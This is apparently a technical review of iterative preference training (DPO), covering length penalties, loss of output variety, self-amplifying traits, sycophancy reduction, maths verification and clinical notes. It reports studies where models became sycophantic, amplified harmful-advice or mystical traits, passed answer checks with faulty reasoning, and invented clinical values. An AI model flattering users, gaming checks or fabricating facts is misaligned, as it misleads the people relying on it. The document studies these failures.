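Length penalties don't always shorten the text much. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), answers after iterative DPO averaged 1,709 characters. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward reduced this to 1,689, and a length term in the loss reduced it to 1,613. These answers also had less excess length to remove than those in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where unpenalised answers were more than three times as long.

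A length penalty can also remove useful text. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the technical report on the Ling language model, found that plain DPO outperformed a length-penalised version, especially on maths and coding, where a solution may need many steps. The report suggests adapting length control to the task. This would matter in clinical writing too, because a per-token penalty applies equally to words that name a drug allergy and words that repeat an earlier sentence.

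### Measuring variety

To measure variety, researchers sample several outputs for the same prompt and compare them. The simplest measure is the share of word sequences that are distinct. Counting single words, "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain six words, four of them distinct, so the score is 0.67. The same calculation works for longer sequences, and researchers often average the scores over several lengths.

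Like BLEU and ROUGE, this measure does not capture similarity in meaning. A second measure therefore converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, calculates the average similarity between pairs of outputs, and subtracts it from 1. A score of zero means the outputs all have the same meaning.

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, used both measures over six rounds of DPO with a likelihood term. They trained Mistral 7B on maths problems, using its correct solutions as the chosen outputs and its incorrect ones as the rejected. In ordinary training, variety declined steadily over the rounds while accuracy rose. Variety among correct solutions fell most on the easiest problems, by 43.8%, compared with 19.7% on the hardest.

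Sampling more solutions made this worse. With 50 solutions per problem instead of 10, ordinary training ended with less variety, although there were more solutions to choose from. The loss seems to depend on which outputs enter the pairs, so Qin and colleagues changed the selection:

1. Put correct and incorrect solutions from all rounds so far into two pools.
2. Remove solutions whose meaning is very unusual, since these are often poor.
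3. Pick one solution at random, then keep adding whichever remaining solution makes the selected set most varied.

These are the results for correct solutions to school maths problems, with 50 samples per problem. Each row shows that method's best round.

| Method | Distinct sequences | Variety of meaning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounds | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% |
| With old solutions added | 0.348 | 0.118 | 71.6% |
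| With varied solutions selected | 0.440 | 0.145 | 71.6% |
| With both | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% |

Most of the increase in variety came from how solutions were selected, and accuracy hardly changed. The training selected solutions using two of the measures also used to score variety, which could have inflated those scores, but variety also improved on measures not used for selection.

Keeping old outputs also reduced the computing needed. Qin and colleagues compared adding 10 new solutions to a pool each round with sampling a fresh set each round, which grew from 10 to 60 in steps of 10. Pooling gave more variety from 60 samples in total than fresh sampling did from 210. Sampling a model more heavily is a poor way to recover kinds of solution it has stopped producing.

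### Variety in stories

A model can lose variety without getting fewer maths problems right, because each problem has one right answer. With story prompts, which have many good answers, readers may notice if the model keeps returning to the same few.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its variety during SFT, whereas Instruct lost most during DPO. DPO had little variety left to remove from Think, and slightly increased it on three maths and coding tasks.

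Variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories still made logically different claims, so they weren't paraphrases of one plot. Each model line had only one DPO stage, so the results show that a single stage can remove a lot of variety, but not how the reduction builds up over rounds.

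Preference training can increase variety if the training signal favours it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compares the variety of model outputs with that of human stories. An instruction-tuned Llama model reached 42% of the human stories' variation in meaning, and reinforcement learning with rewards for variety raised this to 76%. A version of DPO designed to promote variety also beat the instruction-tuned model on every measure of variety, and its stories differed more in meaning than those of any other model tested. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) selects diverse outputs for its preference pairs from those that score above a quality threshold. It reports better quality and more variety in creative writing.

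### How a tone builds up

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a model's attitudes strengthen when it trains on its own outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They used seven traits:

- a mystical, emotional tone, which they call "bliss"
- superstitious optimism, or "lucky"
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
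- cynicism about human nature
- a tendency to give harmful advice
- pessimism about Nvidia's shares

For each trait, the researchers first trained a seed model on examples that showed it. In each later cycle, they trained a model on the previous model's outputs. They ran this loop with SFT on chat answers, with SFT on free-form documents, and with DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the trait appeared in answers to 12 questions, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if any cycle from the fourth onwards scored at least 15 points above the seed model. Because a single high score in those cycles was enough, this definition, if anything, overstates how often traits grew.

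Under SFT, traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew in only 12 of 270 document runs. In chat runs, growth was sensitive to small changes in the set-up. In one case, the lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples but faded with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated several of the chat set-ups in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that kept the original seed model, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained the seed model. Text with amplified traits was often barely usable, and one model with the lucky trait ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

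Results differed with DPO. Roe and colleagues tested it on four traits in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, starting each cycle from the previous checkpoint. The bliss and lucky traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, cynicism grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew. Roe and colleagues did not test sycophancy with DPO.

The judge still rated most of these models as coherent, but their sentences became very short. One bliss model reassured a user with "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." and continued in the same way. The number of plausible next tokens at each step rose at first, so the model had many ways to express the same mood rather than one answer it kept repeating. Repetition was cruder in Zhao and colleagues' six-round experiment, where the same word sequences recurred within an output.

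When each DPO cycle restarted from the initial model, amplification nearly vanished. It appeared only with a constant learning rate and a much larger dataset, and even then it stopped growing after the second cycle.

### Why the pairing rule matters

In these DPO runs, the chosen output always came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected one from the initial model, without anyone judging which was better. This represents users who consistently prefer the newest model.

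Pan and colleagues' formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss shows why a trait would grow. For any text, let $d_t$ be the logarithm of how much more probable it is after cycle $t$ than in the initial model. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every text, exact training gives

$$d_t = \left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)d_{t-1} \quad\text{(continuing)}, \qquad d_t = \frac{1}{\beta}\,d_{t-1} \quad\text{(restarting)}$$

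At a beta of 0.1, both versions would grow explosively if training reached the optimum. But each cycle used at most a few hundred pairs, usually 160 or fewer, so real training would stop far short of it. If training covers 5% of the distance, continuing from the last checkpoint multiplies $d$ by 1.5 each cycle, because the new change adds to the old one. Restarting multiplies $d$ by 0.5, because the model has to rebuild the trait from nothing and reaches only half its previous strength. After five cycles, the trait is 7.6 times as strong with continued training and a thirty-second as strong with restarts. This simple model may also explain why restarting needed more aggressive training before a trait grew at all, but it doesn't explain why the growth then stopped.

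Pairs ranked for quality work differently because both outputs usually come from the same model. Suppose 20% of that model's outputs have a mystical tone and the tone doesn't affect the judge's ranking. About 20% of both the chosen and the rejected outputs will then be mystical, so the pairs don't train the model to change its tone. Under Roe and colleagues' rule, 20% of the chosen outputs might be mystical but only 5% of the rejected ones, so DPO strengthens the tone even if a mystical tone makes the answers worse.

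Traits also grew when the rejected outputs came from the model two rounds back instead of the initial model, because that model was still slightly less mystical or optimistic than the latest one. Wang and colleagues' remedy for outputs that have grown too alike may also strengthen such traits, since it takes many rejected outputs from the original SFT model. Their method grades the outputs first, but any tone the newer model has picked up will still tend to be more common among the chosen outputs.

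Ranking pairs for quality can also strengthen a trait that the judge favours. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a likely example, because users may consistently prefer answers that agree with them.

### Training a model to agree less

Repeated preference training can also weaken a trait if the preferred outputs show less of it. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained models to stop siding with users who ask for personal advice. Their epochs count as rounds here because each one includes generating and labelling new outputs.

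In each round, a frozen copy of the model lists people who might be affected by the user's situation and keeps the three most relevant. The model in training writes ten responses. The frozen copy classifies each response as endorsing the user or pushing back, then judges whether the user and each of the three people would accept that stance. Responses that everyone would accept become chosen outputs, and responses that anyone would veto become rejected ones. Training uses DPO with a likelihood term on the chosen output.

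The main measure is the endorsement rate: among responses that clearly endorse or criticise what the user did, the share that endorse it. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Prompts | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 82.6% | 83.4% | 70.1% | 45.0% | 49.6% (people's rate) |
| Stated intent to cause harm | 52.3% | 9.2% | 4.1% | 2.7% | 0% |

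On harmful plans, the first round produced most of the change. On general advice it had no measurable effect, but the change grew with each later round. By the third, the rate was slightly below the human rate, though within the margin of error. The labels contain no target rate that would stop training there, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that more rounds would make the model too critical. They had tuned the prompts and settings on separate advice questions to match the human rate.

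The trained model already showed signs of being too critical when responding to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. It sided less often with posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, but it also condemned more of those judged to be in the right.

The labels affect the result. In a control where the model picked the response it preferred, without simulating the people affected, its endorsement rate on general advice ended at 88.9%, slightly above where it began, and more rounds would not have fixed that.

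### When the model answered in the wrong voice

As a side effect of the training, some responses were in the voice of a person from the user's story and described, for example, how hurt that person felt. This happened in 3.4% of responses to general advice questions and 26.7% of responses to people who intended harm.

This seems to have come from how the responses were written and vetoed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had the model write some of the ten responses from an affected person's point of view, to make sure that some criticised the user. The vetoes depended only on whether a response endorsed or criticised the user, so a critical response in the wrong voice could still become a chosen output.

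Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training objective causes the wrong-voice responses, and their tests of the likelihood term's weight support this. With plain DPO, which omits this term, only 0.6% of responses to advice questions were in the wrong voice, but the endorsement rate stayed at 80.2%. At the weight they adopted, 0.5, 1.8% of responses were in the wrong voice and the endorsement rate was 57.3%. At 0.8, 12.9% were in the wrong voice and the endorsement rate was 33.2%. The likelihood term makes the model imitate everything about a chosen output, including who seems to be speaking, but without it the model barely learned to disagree.

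One more round of preference training corrected the voice. The frozen copy sorted new responses by whether an assistant or a character seemed to be speaking, and those that sounded like the assistant became the chosen outputs. The share of responses in the wrong voice fell to 0.6% on general advice and 4.9% on harmful plans. The endorsement rates hardly changed, at 48.6% and 2.8% respectively.

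## Do gains last longer where answers can be checked?

On maths problems with known answers, correct labels seem to prevent the worst declines, but gains still fade, usually within about four rounds. Wrong labels therefore don't seem to be the only reason repeated rounds stop helping. If they were, a model should keep improving for as long as it still got some problems wrong.

### Four rounds on the same problems

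In 2024, Pang and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO on school maths problems, counting a solution as correct if its final number matched the known answer. Current models solve nearly all such problems, so the trend matters more here than the scores. The last column shows the share of remaining errors that each round removed.

| Round | Accuracy | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
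| Start | 55.6% | | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 17.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 4.9 | 18% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 3.1 | 14% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 0.5 | 3% |

The share of errors removed also shrank, so the slowdown isn't just because a model close to 100% has few points left to gain. The final gain is six or seven of the 1,319 test problems and could be due to chance.

Doubling the number of preference pairs in the first round raised accuracy only from 73.1% to 74.8%. Splitting the same total across two rounds, with new solutions in the second, raised it to 78.0%. This is good evidence that repeating the process helps more than adding pairs alone, although the second round also reset the reference model.

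One reason for the slowdown is that correct labels don't always produce a pair. The sampled solutions to a problem must include a right one and a wrong one. If the model solves the problem with probability $p$, the chance of getting both in $N$ samples is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

With 30 samples, the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect answer to pair is almost 100% when the probability $p$ that a sample is correct is one half. It falls to 26% when $p$ is 99% or 1%, and to 3% when $p$ is 0.1%. Problems therefore drop out of training once the model has mastered them, and those it almost never solves rarely enter.

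Pang and colleagues made sampling more random in rounds three and four, hoping to get enough wrong solutions, and added the human-written solution where the model might not have produced a correct one. Gains still faded despite both changes.

### Six rounds against reinforcement learning

Tu, Lin and colleagues (*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, 2025) ran six rounds of training, which they call "epochs", on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths. They used about 8,000 competition problems, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution. They compared the result with two models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point and on the same problems.

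| Training | Average of five tests | Average of the three largest | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 35.3% | |
| Six rounds of DPO | 48.2% | 49.0% | 4 A800 GPUs, about 1 day |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 48.8% | 49.4% | 32 H100 GPUs, 1.5 days |
| PURE-VR | 47.7% | 52.8% | 8 A100 GPUs, 1 day |

Tu and colleagues conclude from the average of five tests that DPO matches reinforcement learning. But two of the tests have only 40 and 30 questions, and a single question on the smaller one changes the average by 0.67 points, more than the gap between DPO and either reinforcement learning method, PURE-VR or SimpleRL-Zero. On the three larger tests, PURE-VR leads DPO by 3.8 points. DPO therefore came close to SimpleRL-Zero with less than a tenth of its GPU time, and fell somewhat short of PURE-VR with half of its GPU time.

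In Tu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy had nearly stopped rising after three rounds. They then made sampling more random for rounds four and five, and again for round six, and reported further gains. They don't report a six-round run with the randomness held constant, so it's unclear how much the extra rounds would have added without the change. They also say that DPO lacks the exploration needed to keep improving a model over long training.

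A separate three-round run on the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B gives a better idea of what the later rounds do. In that run, a reward model chose the pairs and received new training each round. These are the results on 500 competition problems:

| Method of answering | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 64.2% | 71.8% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Most common of 64 answers | 78.4% | 81.4% | 80.6% | 81.0% |

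After the first round, single answers improved by another 3.2 points while the majority vote stayed flat. The later rounds mostly trained the model to give its most common answer more often, which is the sharpening that theory predicts. Sharpening wasn't the only effect, though, because the majority vote also rose on Minerva, a test of university-level science problems, from 31.6% after round one to 37.5% after round three.

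### How exact do the labels need to be?

Tu and colleagues also compared sources of labels over a single round. Qwen2.5 7B initially averaged 56.7% on four tests. Labels from known answers raised this to 63.0%, and labels from reward models raised it to between 62.2% and 64.0%. Known answers had no clear advantage, although they had also helped to select the reward models' training data.

The starting model made a much bigger difference. With the same labels, the average rose by 6.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 4.7 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Tu and colleagues suggest that Llama did not already check its own work, so training had no such behaviour to strengthen.

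Labels can be useful even when the answers haven't been verified. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) treated GPT-4o's answer to each maths problem as correct, then in later training used the majority answer from the model being trained. Accuracy on competition problems rose from 58.3% to 68.6%. Using GPT-4o's answers first worked better than the reverse order. However, they had collected about 1.6 million problems, and that much data may make up for many wrong labels.

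An answer check can also make mistakes, since a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyses this for iterative DPO. If the model reasons correctly with probability $\alpha$, and a faulty solution passes the check with probability $\epsilon$, the overall pass rate is

$$\rho = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

Suppose 1% of faulty solutions pass the check. Then about 1% of the passing solutions are faulty on a problem the model solves properly half the time, but about two thirds are faulty on a problem it solves properly only 0.5% of the time. Sampling more solutions per problem brings in more of these rarely solved problems, so it can add the least reliable labels just as the easier problems run out.

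### Can the model already solve the problem?

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) give the most detailed study of these limits in *Progress or Regress?*. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on four tasks: common-sense questions, school maths, competition maths and short programs. The first iteration was always SFT on the dataset's solutions. In each later iteration, the model wrote 50 outputs per problem, which were checked against known answers.

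One study compared repeated SFT on correct outputs, repeated DPO, and a schedule that alternated the two. Accuracy generally rose at first, then flattened or slipped after four or five iterations. For repeated DPO, that was three or four rounds of DPO, since the first iteration was SFT.

No method was best everywhere. Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to correct-answer coverage, which is the average share of a model's sampled answers that are correct, measured after the first iteration. If a model gets 40 of 50 samples right on one problem and 10 of 50 on another, its coverage is 0.5. The table gives each method's best accuracy on the two maths tasks.

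| Model and task | Coverage | First iteration | Repeated SFT | Repeated DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, school | 0.40 | 41.6% | 53.9% | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| Mistral, school | 0.63 | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3, school | 0.80 | 66.4% | 69.1% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama 2, competition | 0.17 | 5.9% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Mistral, competition | 0.14 | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
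| Llama 3, competition | 0.28 | 15.3% | 18.7% | 15.7% | 17.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that methods that include DPO work best when coverage is above 0.5, and that repeated SFT works best when it is lower. Eleven of their 12 combinations of model and task fit this rule. The exception is Mistral on competition maths, where alternating SFT and DPO worked best even though coverage was the lowest of the 12.

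The threshold deserves less trust, because Wu and colleagues derived it from the same 12 cases they use it to explain, and some coverage figures look wrong. Llama 2's coverage on programs is listed as 0.54, for example, but only 19% of its single answers were correct, and the two numbers should be close. The general idea is still plausible, because a model that rarely succeeds has few correct solutions to contrast with its failures. On competition maths, repeated DPO raised Llama 3's score by only 0.4 points, even though every label came from a known answer.

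Wu and colleagues then asked whether the improved models had learned to solve new problems, using only Mistral for this and the following tests. They gave the first-iteration model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had got wrong and a later model had got right. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that training added hardly any new abilities and mainly made the model better at choosing among answers it could already produce.

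This is fairly convincing for maths and programs, but a test that allows many attempts is easy to pass. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Even random guessing would almost always find the right answer to a five-option common-sense question in 64 attempts.

### Fewer kinds of solution, and easier problems

Variety fell over the iterations with all three methods, among both correct and incorrect answers. Wu and colleagues measured it by distinct word sequences, similarity of meaning and, for maths, the share of distinct equations in a set of solutions. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than SFT did.

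They also tested whether training on school maths helped with unfamiliar problems, using algebra questions at five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy fell with repeated SFT and with the alternating schedule, but rose with repeated DPO. To see where the gain came from, they calculated what they call group disparity:

$$\text{disparity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

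Suppose a model solves 40% of problems at level 1, the easiest, and 5% at level 5, for a disparity of 0.875. If training changes these to 55% and 4%, the disparity rises to 0.93. Average accuracy over the two levels also rises, from 22.5% to 29.5%, so the average alone doesn't show the loss on hard problems.

The disparity between easy and hard problems did widen with repeated DPO, and Wu and colleagues say the model got better at the easy ones and worse at the hard ones. But the disparity can also widen when a model improves on both, as it would if accuracy rose from 40% to 55% on level 1 and from 5% to 6% on level 5.

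### What newer work has confirmed or changed

Later studies, mostly of reinforcement learning with checked answers, confirm the loss of variety. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares the correct solutions of a small Qwen 2.5 model before and after GRPO, a method that scores each output against others for the same prompt. Variety fell on all six maths tests by all three measures. It again fell most on the easiest problems, with the score for different equations dropping by 35% on school maths and 8% on olympiad problems.

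*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) attributes the loss to the training objective. The usual KL term penalises outputs outside the ideal distribution but does little to keep a model from ceasing to produce some of the correct ones. A model trained with a different objective to write computer-checked proofs solved more theorems in 256 attempts than earlier methods had. DPO derives from the same kind of KL term, so the argument probably applies to it too, but the paper did not test repeated DPO.

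*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a model can learn to solve new problems even when its overall success over many attempts falls. Researchers had taken such a fall as a sign that training taught models nothing new. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one problem in a single attempt from zero to 50%, while its chance on each of two others falls from 3% to zero. With 64 attempts per problem, the model will almost certainly solve the first, but it can no longer solve the other two, each of which it would have solved 86% of the time before training. The number of problems it can expect to solve therefore falls.

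According to this explanation, most of the damage comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. In the paper, single-answer accuracy on new problems also levelled off after a few passes over the data, while accuracy on the training problems kept climbing. Dropping mastered problems early would be an easy precaution in iterative DPO too.

### When success is already close to its ceiling

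Sometimes gains stop because the model already does nearly as well as the task allows. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) simulated four rounds of deployment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model negotiated with another copy of itself. The six games included selling second-hand goods and dividing a sum of money. After each batch of 400 conversations, the researchers trained a second model to predict the final outcome from each reply, then used GRPO to favour replies predicted to lead to good outcomes. Like repeated DPO, this process cycles through generating new outputs, scoring them and training on them, though the training algorithm is different.

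The value of a deal in these games can be calculated, so nobody has to judge style. In two games, the share of conversations that ended in agreement passed 95% after the first round, and in a third it started near that level. Raising that share from 95% to 100% could add only about 5% to the average return if the quality of the deals stayed the same. Returns in later rounds sometimes levelled off or dipped slightly.

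Jiang and colleagues therefore kept the best model from the four rounds instead of the last one. They chose it by its results in the training scenarios and reported its performance in separate ones. In the money-dividing game, that performance rose from 0.80 to 0.99, where 1 is the value of an immediate even split.

### Legal answers and the reasoning behind them

Two specialised tasks from 2026 combine free text with something a program can check. In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no questions about contracts, tax law and privacy policies, and to explain their answers. In each round, a stronger model analysed the small model's mistakes, then wrote a rejected answer that repeated the same kind of error and a chosen answer that corrected it. The researchers kept only the pairs that confused the small model.

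Li and colleagues ran a four-round test on two datasets where the final yes-or-no answer can be checked against a known one. A judge model, Qwen3 8B, also looked for errors in the explanation, and automatically failed it if the final answer was wrong. The largest gain came around the second round, typically in the judge's score, and further rounds added little. The paper charts the results by round but doesn't state the size of that gain.

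The results of the full method for the larger model, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 as teacher, show how far correct answers and sound explanations can differ:

| Dataset | Correct answers, before | After | Sound explanations, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 79% | 96% | 70% | 89% |
| Tax law | 66% | 73% | 37% | 42% |
| Privacy policies | 47% | 85% | 30% | 59% |

On privacy policies, 26% of the trained model's responses had the right answer but an explanation that the judge rejected. The judge may also miss errors. In the paper's main example, the question is whether a policy says that advertisers or other third parties collect a device identifier. The clause says only that the app collects it, and refers to a section on advertising. The untrained model therefore answered no, but the label is yes. After training, the model answered yes, partly on the grounds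 that automatic collection often involves third parties. This matches the label but relies on what apps usually do rather than on the clause.

### Explanations tested by experiment

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained models to describe features, patterns inside a language model that each respond to a particular kind of text. Their check tests the description itself:

1. The explainer writes six descriptions of a feature.
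2. Another model writes four short texts from each description.
3. The researchers run these through the original language model and record how strongly the feature responds.
4. The description with the strongest response becomes the chosen output, and a plausible one with a clearly weaker response becomes the rejected one.

After SFT, He and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO. For a Llama 3.1 8B model, the share of generated texts that triggered the feature rose by 26 points in the first round. Scores rose by 20 points on a test of whether descriptions separate triggering from neutral texts, and by 5 points on a test of whether they predict the feature's effect on the model's writing. The second round improved all three measures further, but He and colleagues give no figures for these gains.

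In one example, a second round improved the explainer's description of a feature. After SFT, the explainer said the feature responded to HTML tags in general, and after round one, to a tag for table footnotes. Test sentences based on these descriptions did not trigger the feature. After round two, the explainer named the tags for superscript text, and every test sentence triggered it.

When the researchers used the check to choose from ten descriptions instead of two, the chosen descriptions triggered features more reliably but predicted the features' effect on the model's writing less well. Choosing the strongest response from more candidates made the descriptions narrower.

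### What correct labels can't fix

Checking answers seems to protect against serious decline. In the *CREAM* experiments, Llama 3's accuracy fell sharply when the model labelled its own outputs, whereas in these maths experiments with checked answers, accuracy fell only slightly at worst. But checking can't supply a solution the model never finds, and repeated training still concentrates its outputs on fewer kinds of solution.

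Checking final answers doesn't improve qualities the check doesn't measure, such as clarity. A confusing solution with the right final number can be chosen over a clear one with a slip in the last line. More rounds would then reinforce the confusing style, and accuracy scores would not show it.

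## What has preference training done for clinical notes?

Two doctors can write good notes about the same visit with hardly a sentence in common, so researchers have to judge generated notes by reference texts and expert ratings. By these measures, DPO has usually improved clinical notes, and in one fairly clear comparison it improved accuracy more than fluency. But most studies ran only one round. LLaMA-Clinic went through five, and its developers published no scores for the last two.

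### Five rounds for LLaMA-Clinic

In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write two sections of a clinical note from a conversation between doctor and patient. The "Subjective" section covers the patient's complaint and history, and the "Assessment and Plan" section covers the doctor's reasoning and next steps.

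Existing reference notes varied a lot in style and quality, so the physicians on the team first agreed on a standard format. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro then wrote new reference notes in that format. Training had four stages:

1. The model continued its general pretraining on text from hospital discharge summaries.
2. SFT used Gemini's notes for half of 1,358 conversations, most of them synthetic.
3. Three rounds of DPO used the other half. Gemini's note was always the chosen output, and a new note from the current model was the rejected one.
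4. Two more rounds of DPO used 147 conversations. Physicians picked the best and worst of three notes from the current model and made small corrections to the best one.

The table shows ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with Gemini's notes, for the model later used in the physician rounds. Temperature sets how random the sampling is, and at lower values the model picks its most likely words more often.

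| Section | Temperature | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 1.0 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.480 | 0.488 |
| Assessment and Plan | 1.0 | 0.306 | 0.433 | 0.514 | 0.518 |
| Subjective | 0.6 | 0.439 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.535 |
| Assessment and Plan | 0.6 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.539 | 0.541 |

At a temperature of 1.0, the three rounds raised the score from 0.35 to 0.49 for Subjective and from 0.31 to 0.52 for Assessment and Plan. The third round added less than 0.01 to each score, on a validation set of only 20 conversations.

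Much of this gain may come from the text being less random. Lowering the SFT model's temperature to 0.6, with no preference training, raised its Assessment and Plan score from 0.31 to 0.48. That is more than four fifths of what three rounds of DPO achieved at temperature 1.0. For Subjective, the share was about two thirds. DPO still helped at the lower temperature, but most of the gain came from the first round, including nearly all of it for Assessment and Plan.

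The gain also looks larger because the model had got worse before DPO began. Llama 2's standard chat version, with no extra training, scored 0.36 and 0.45 at a temperature of 1.0. Measured from that baseline, the gain for Assessment and Plan is 0.06 instead of 0.21. Wang and colleagues blame the discharge summaries for weakening the model's ability to follow instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version trained without them also scored below the standard model after SFT, at 0.29 and 0.33.

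Gemini wrote both the chosen outputs and the reference notes, so a rising score mainly shows that the model learned to imitate Gemini. More SFT might have produced some of the same gain, since Pan and colleagues found that DPO can act much like SFT on pairs built roughly this way. Wang and colleagues don't report a run that used the second half of the conversations for SFT.

The rounds also failed easily. At a learning rate four times higher, one version of the model fell from 0.51 to 0.33 on Subjective in its third round. A smaller version with 7 billion parameters fell from 0.49 to 0.09 on Assessment and Plan in its second round, and often wrote the wrong section or nothing. At a tenth of the final learning rate, DPO changed little.

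### What the physicians' choices added

The two physician rounds are closer to what a hospital might do with its own staff. In the first round, the physicians complained most often about inaccurate or invented information. After the model had trained on their choices and corrections, two of the three physicians said the notes were much better and contained less invented information.

But the sampling temperature changed at the same time. All the notes in the first physician round were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while those in the second were sampled at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that physicians tended to prefer notes written at lower temperatures. Some of the improvement the physicians saw may therefore have come from the lower temperatures rather than from DPO.

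Neither the paper nor its supplement gives scores for either physician round, so readers can't tell what the second round added. The researchers stopped after that round because labelling took so much of the physicians' time, and they recommend that future projects continue until performance levels off.

Three other physicians then rated notes for 40 new conversations, without knowing whether a physician, Gemini or LLaMA-Clinic had written them. They scored accuracy, completeness and readiness for real use from 1 to 5. LLaMA-Clinic's notes were acceptable or better on all three criteria in 90.4% of evaluations. Length probably didn't influence the ratings much, since the median note was 128 words for LLaMA-Clinic and 118 for the physicians.

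Under the scoring rules, a note could be rated "acceptable" even if it contained minor false or invented content and needed some editing. However, one of the physicians reviewed the 31 LLaMA-Clinic notes that he had marked down for accuracy or completeness, and expected none of them to cause harm.

For Assessment and Plan, LLaMA-Clinic scored 0.1 points higher than the physicians on readiness for use (the paper gives 4.2 against 4.1 in one place and 4.1 against 4.0 in another). It scored slightly lower on accuracy, and Gemini had the highest scores on all three criteria. Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests on these ratings. They suggest that physicians may tolerate small factual errors in a note that needs less editing. That tolerance is reasonable for someone who always proofreads, but it means that a note can score higher on readiness even when it is less accurate.

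The physicians rated only the finished model, not the SFT model or the version that preceded the physician rounds. The results are good evidence that a small model can write usable notes from staged conversations, but they don't show which stage of training made the notes usable.

### Nursing notes that read better

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, report large gains from one round of DPO. They trained Mistral 7B to rewrite informal intensive-care nursing notes about patients with heart failure in a clear, standard format. They had three versions of each of 7,070 notes: a GPT rewrite, a Mistral rewrite, and the original. Ranking the versions in that order produced 21,210 preference pairs.

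After training, BLEU rose from 0.173 to 0.318 and BERTScore from 0.828 to 0.891. Clinical experts also rated 100 notes from each source on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Quality | Mistral | Mistral after DPO | GPT rewrites | Notes by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2 | 79.6 | 94.1 | 98.0 |
| Completeness | 62.8 | 77.3 | 92.7 | 97.5 |
| Logical consistency | 67.4 | 81.5 | 95.3 | 98.3 |
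| Readability | 76.1 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| Structural clarity | 83.7 | 89.7 | 95.9 | 98.5 |

Neither accuracy nor readability clearly improved more than the other. Accuracy rose by 14.4 points and readability by 11.1, but readability started closer to a perfect score. DPO closed 41% of the gap to a perfect score in accuracy and 46% in readability.

The accuracy ratings are also hard to interpret. Beside one example, the paper lists an accuracy of 60.0 for the original note and 65.2 for Mistral's rewrite, but a rewrite can't be more faithful to a note than the note itself. The experts may have counted clear presentation as accuracy. The scores beside the rewrites match the averages in the table, so they may not describe this note.

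In the same example, the nurse had recorded that PEEP, a ventilator setting, was down to 7.5, the oxygen level to 50%, and the inspiratory pressure to 22. After DPO, Mistral wrote that the inspiratory pressure had come down from 12 to 7.5 and the oxygen level from 60% to 50%. It invented both starting values, attached the 7.5 to the wrong setting and dropped the 22. The untrained model had also confused the settings but hadn't invented starting values. Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe the DPO version as substantially more accurate.

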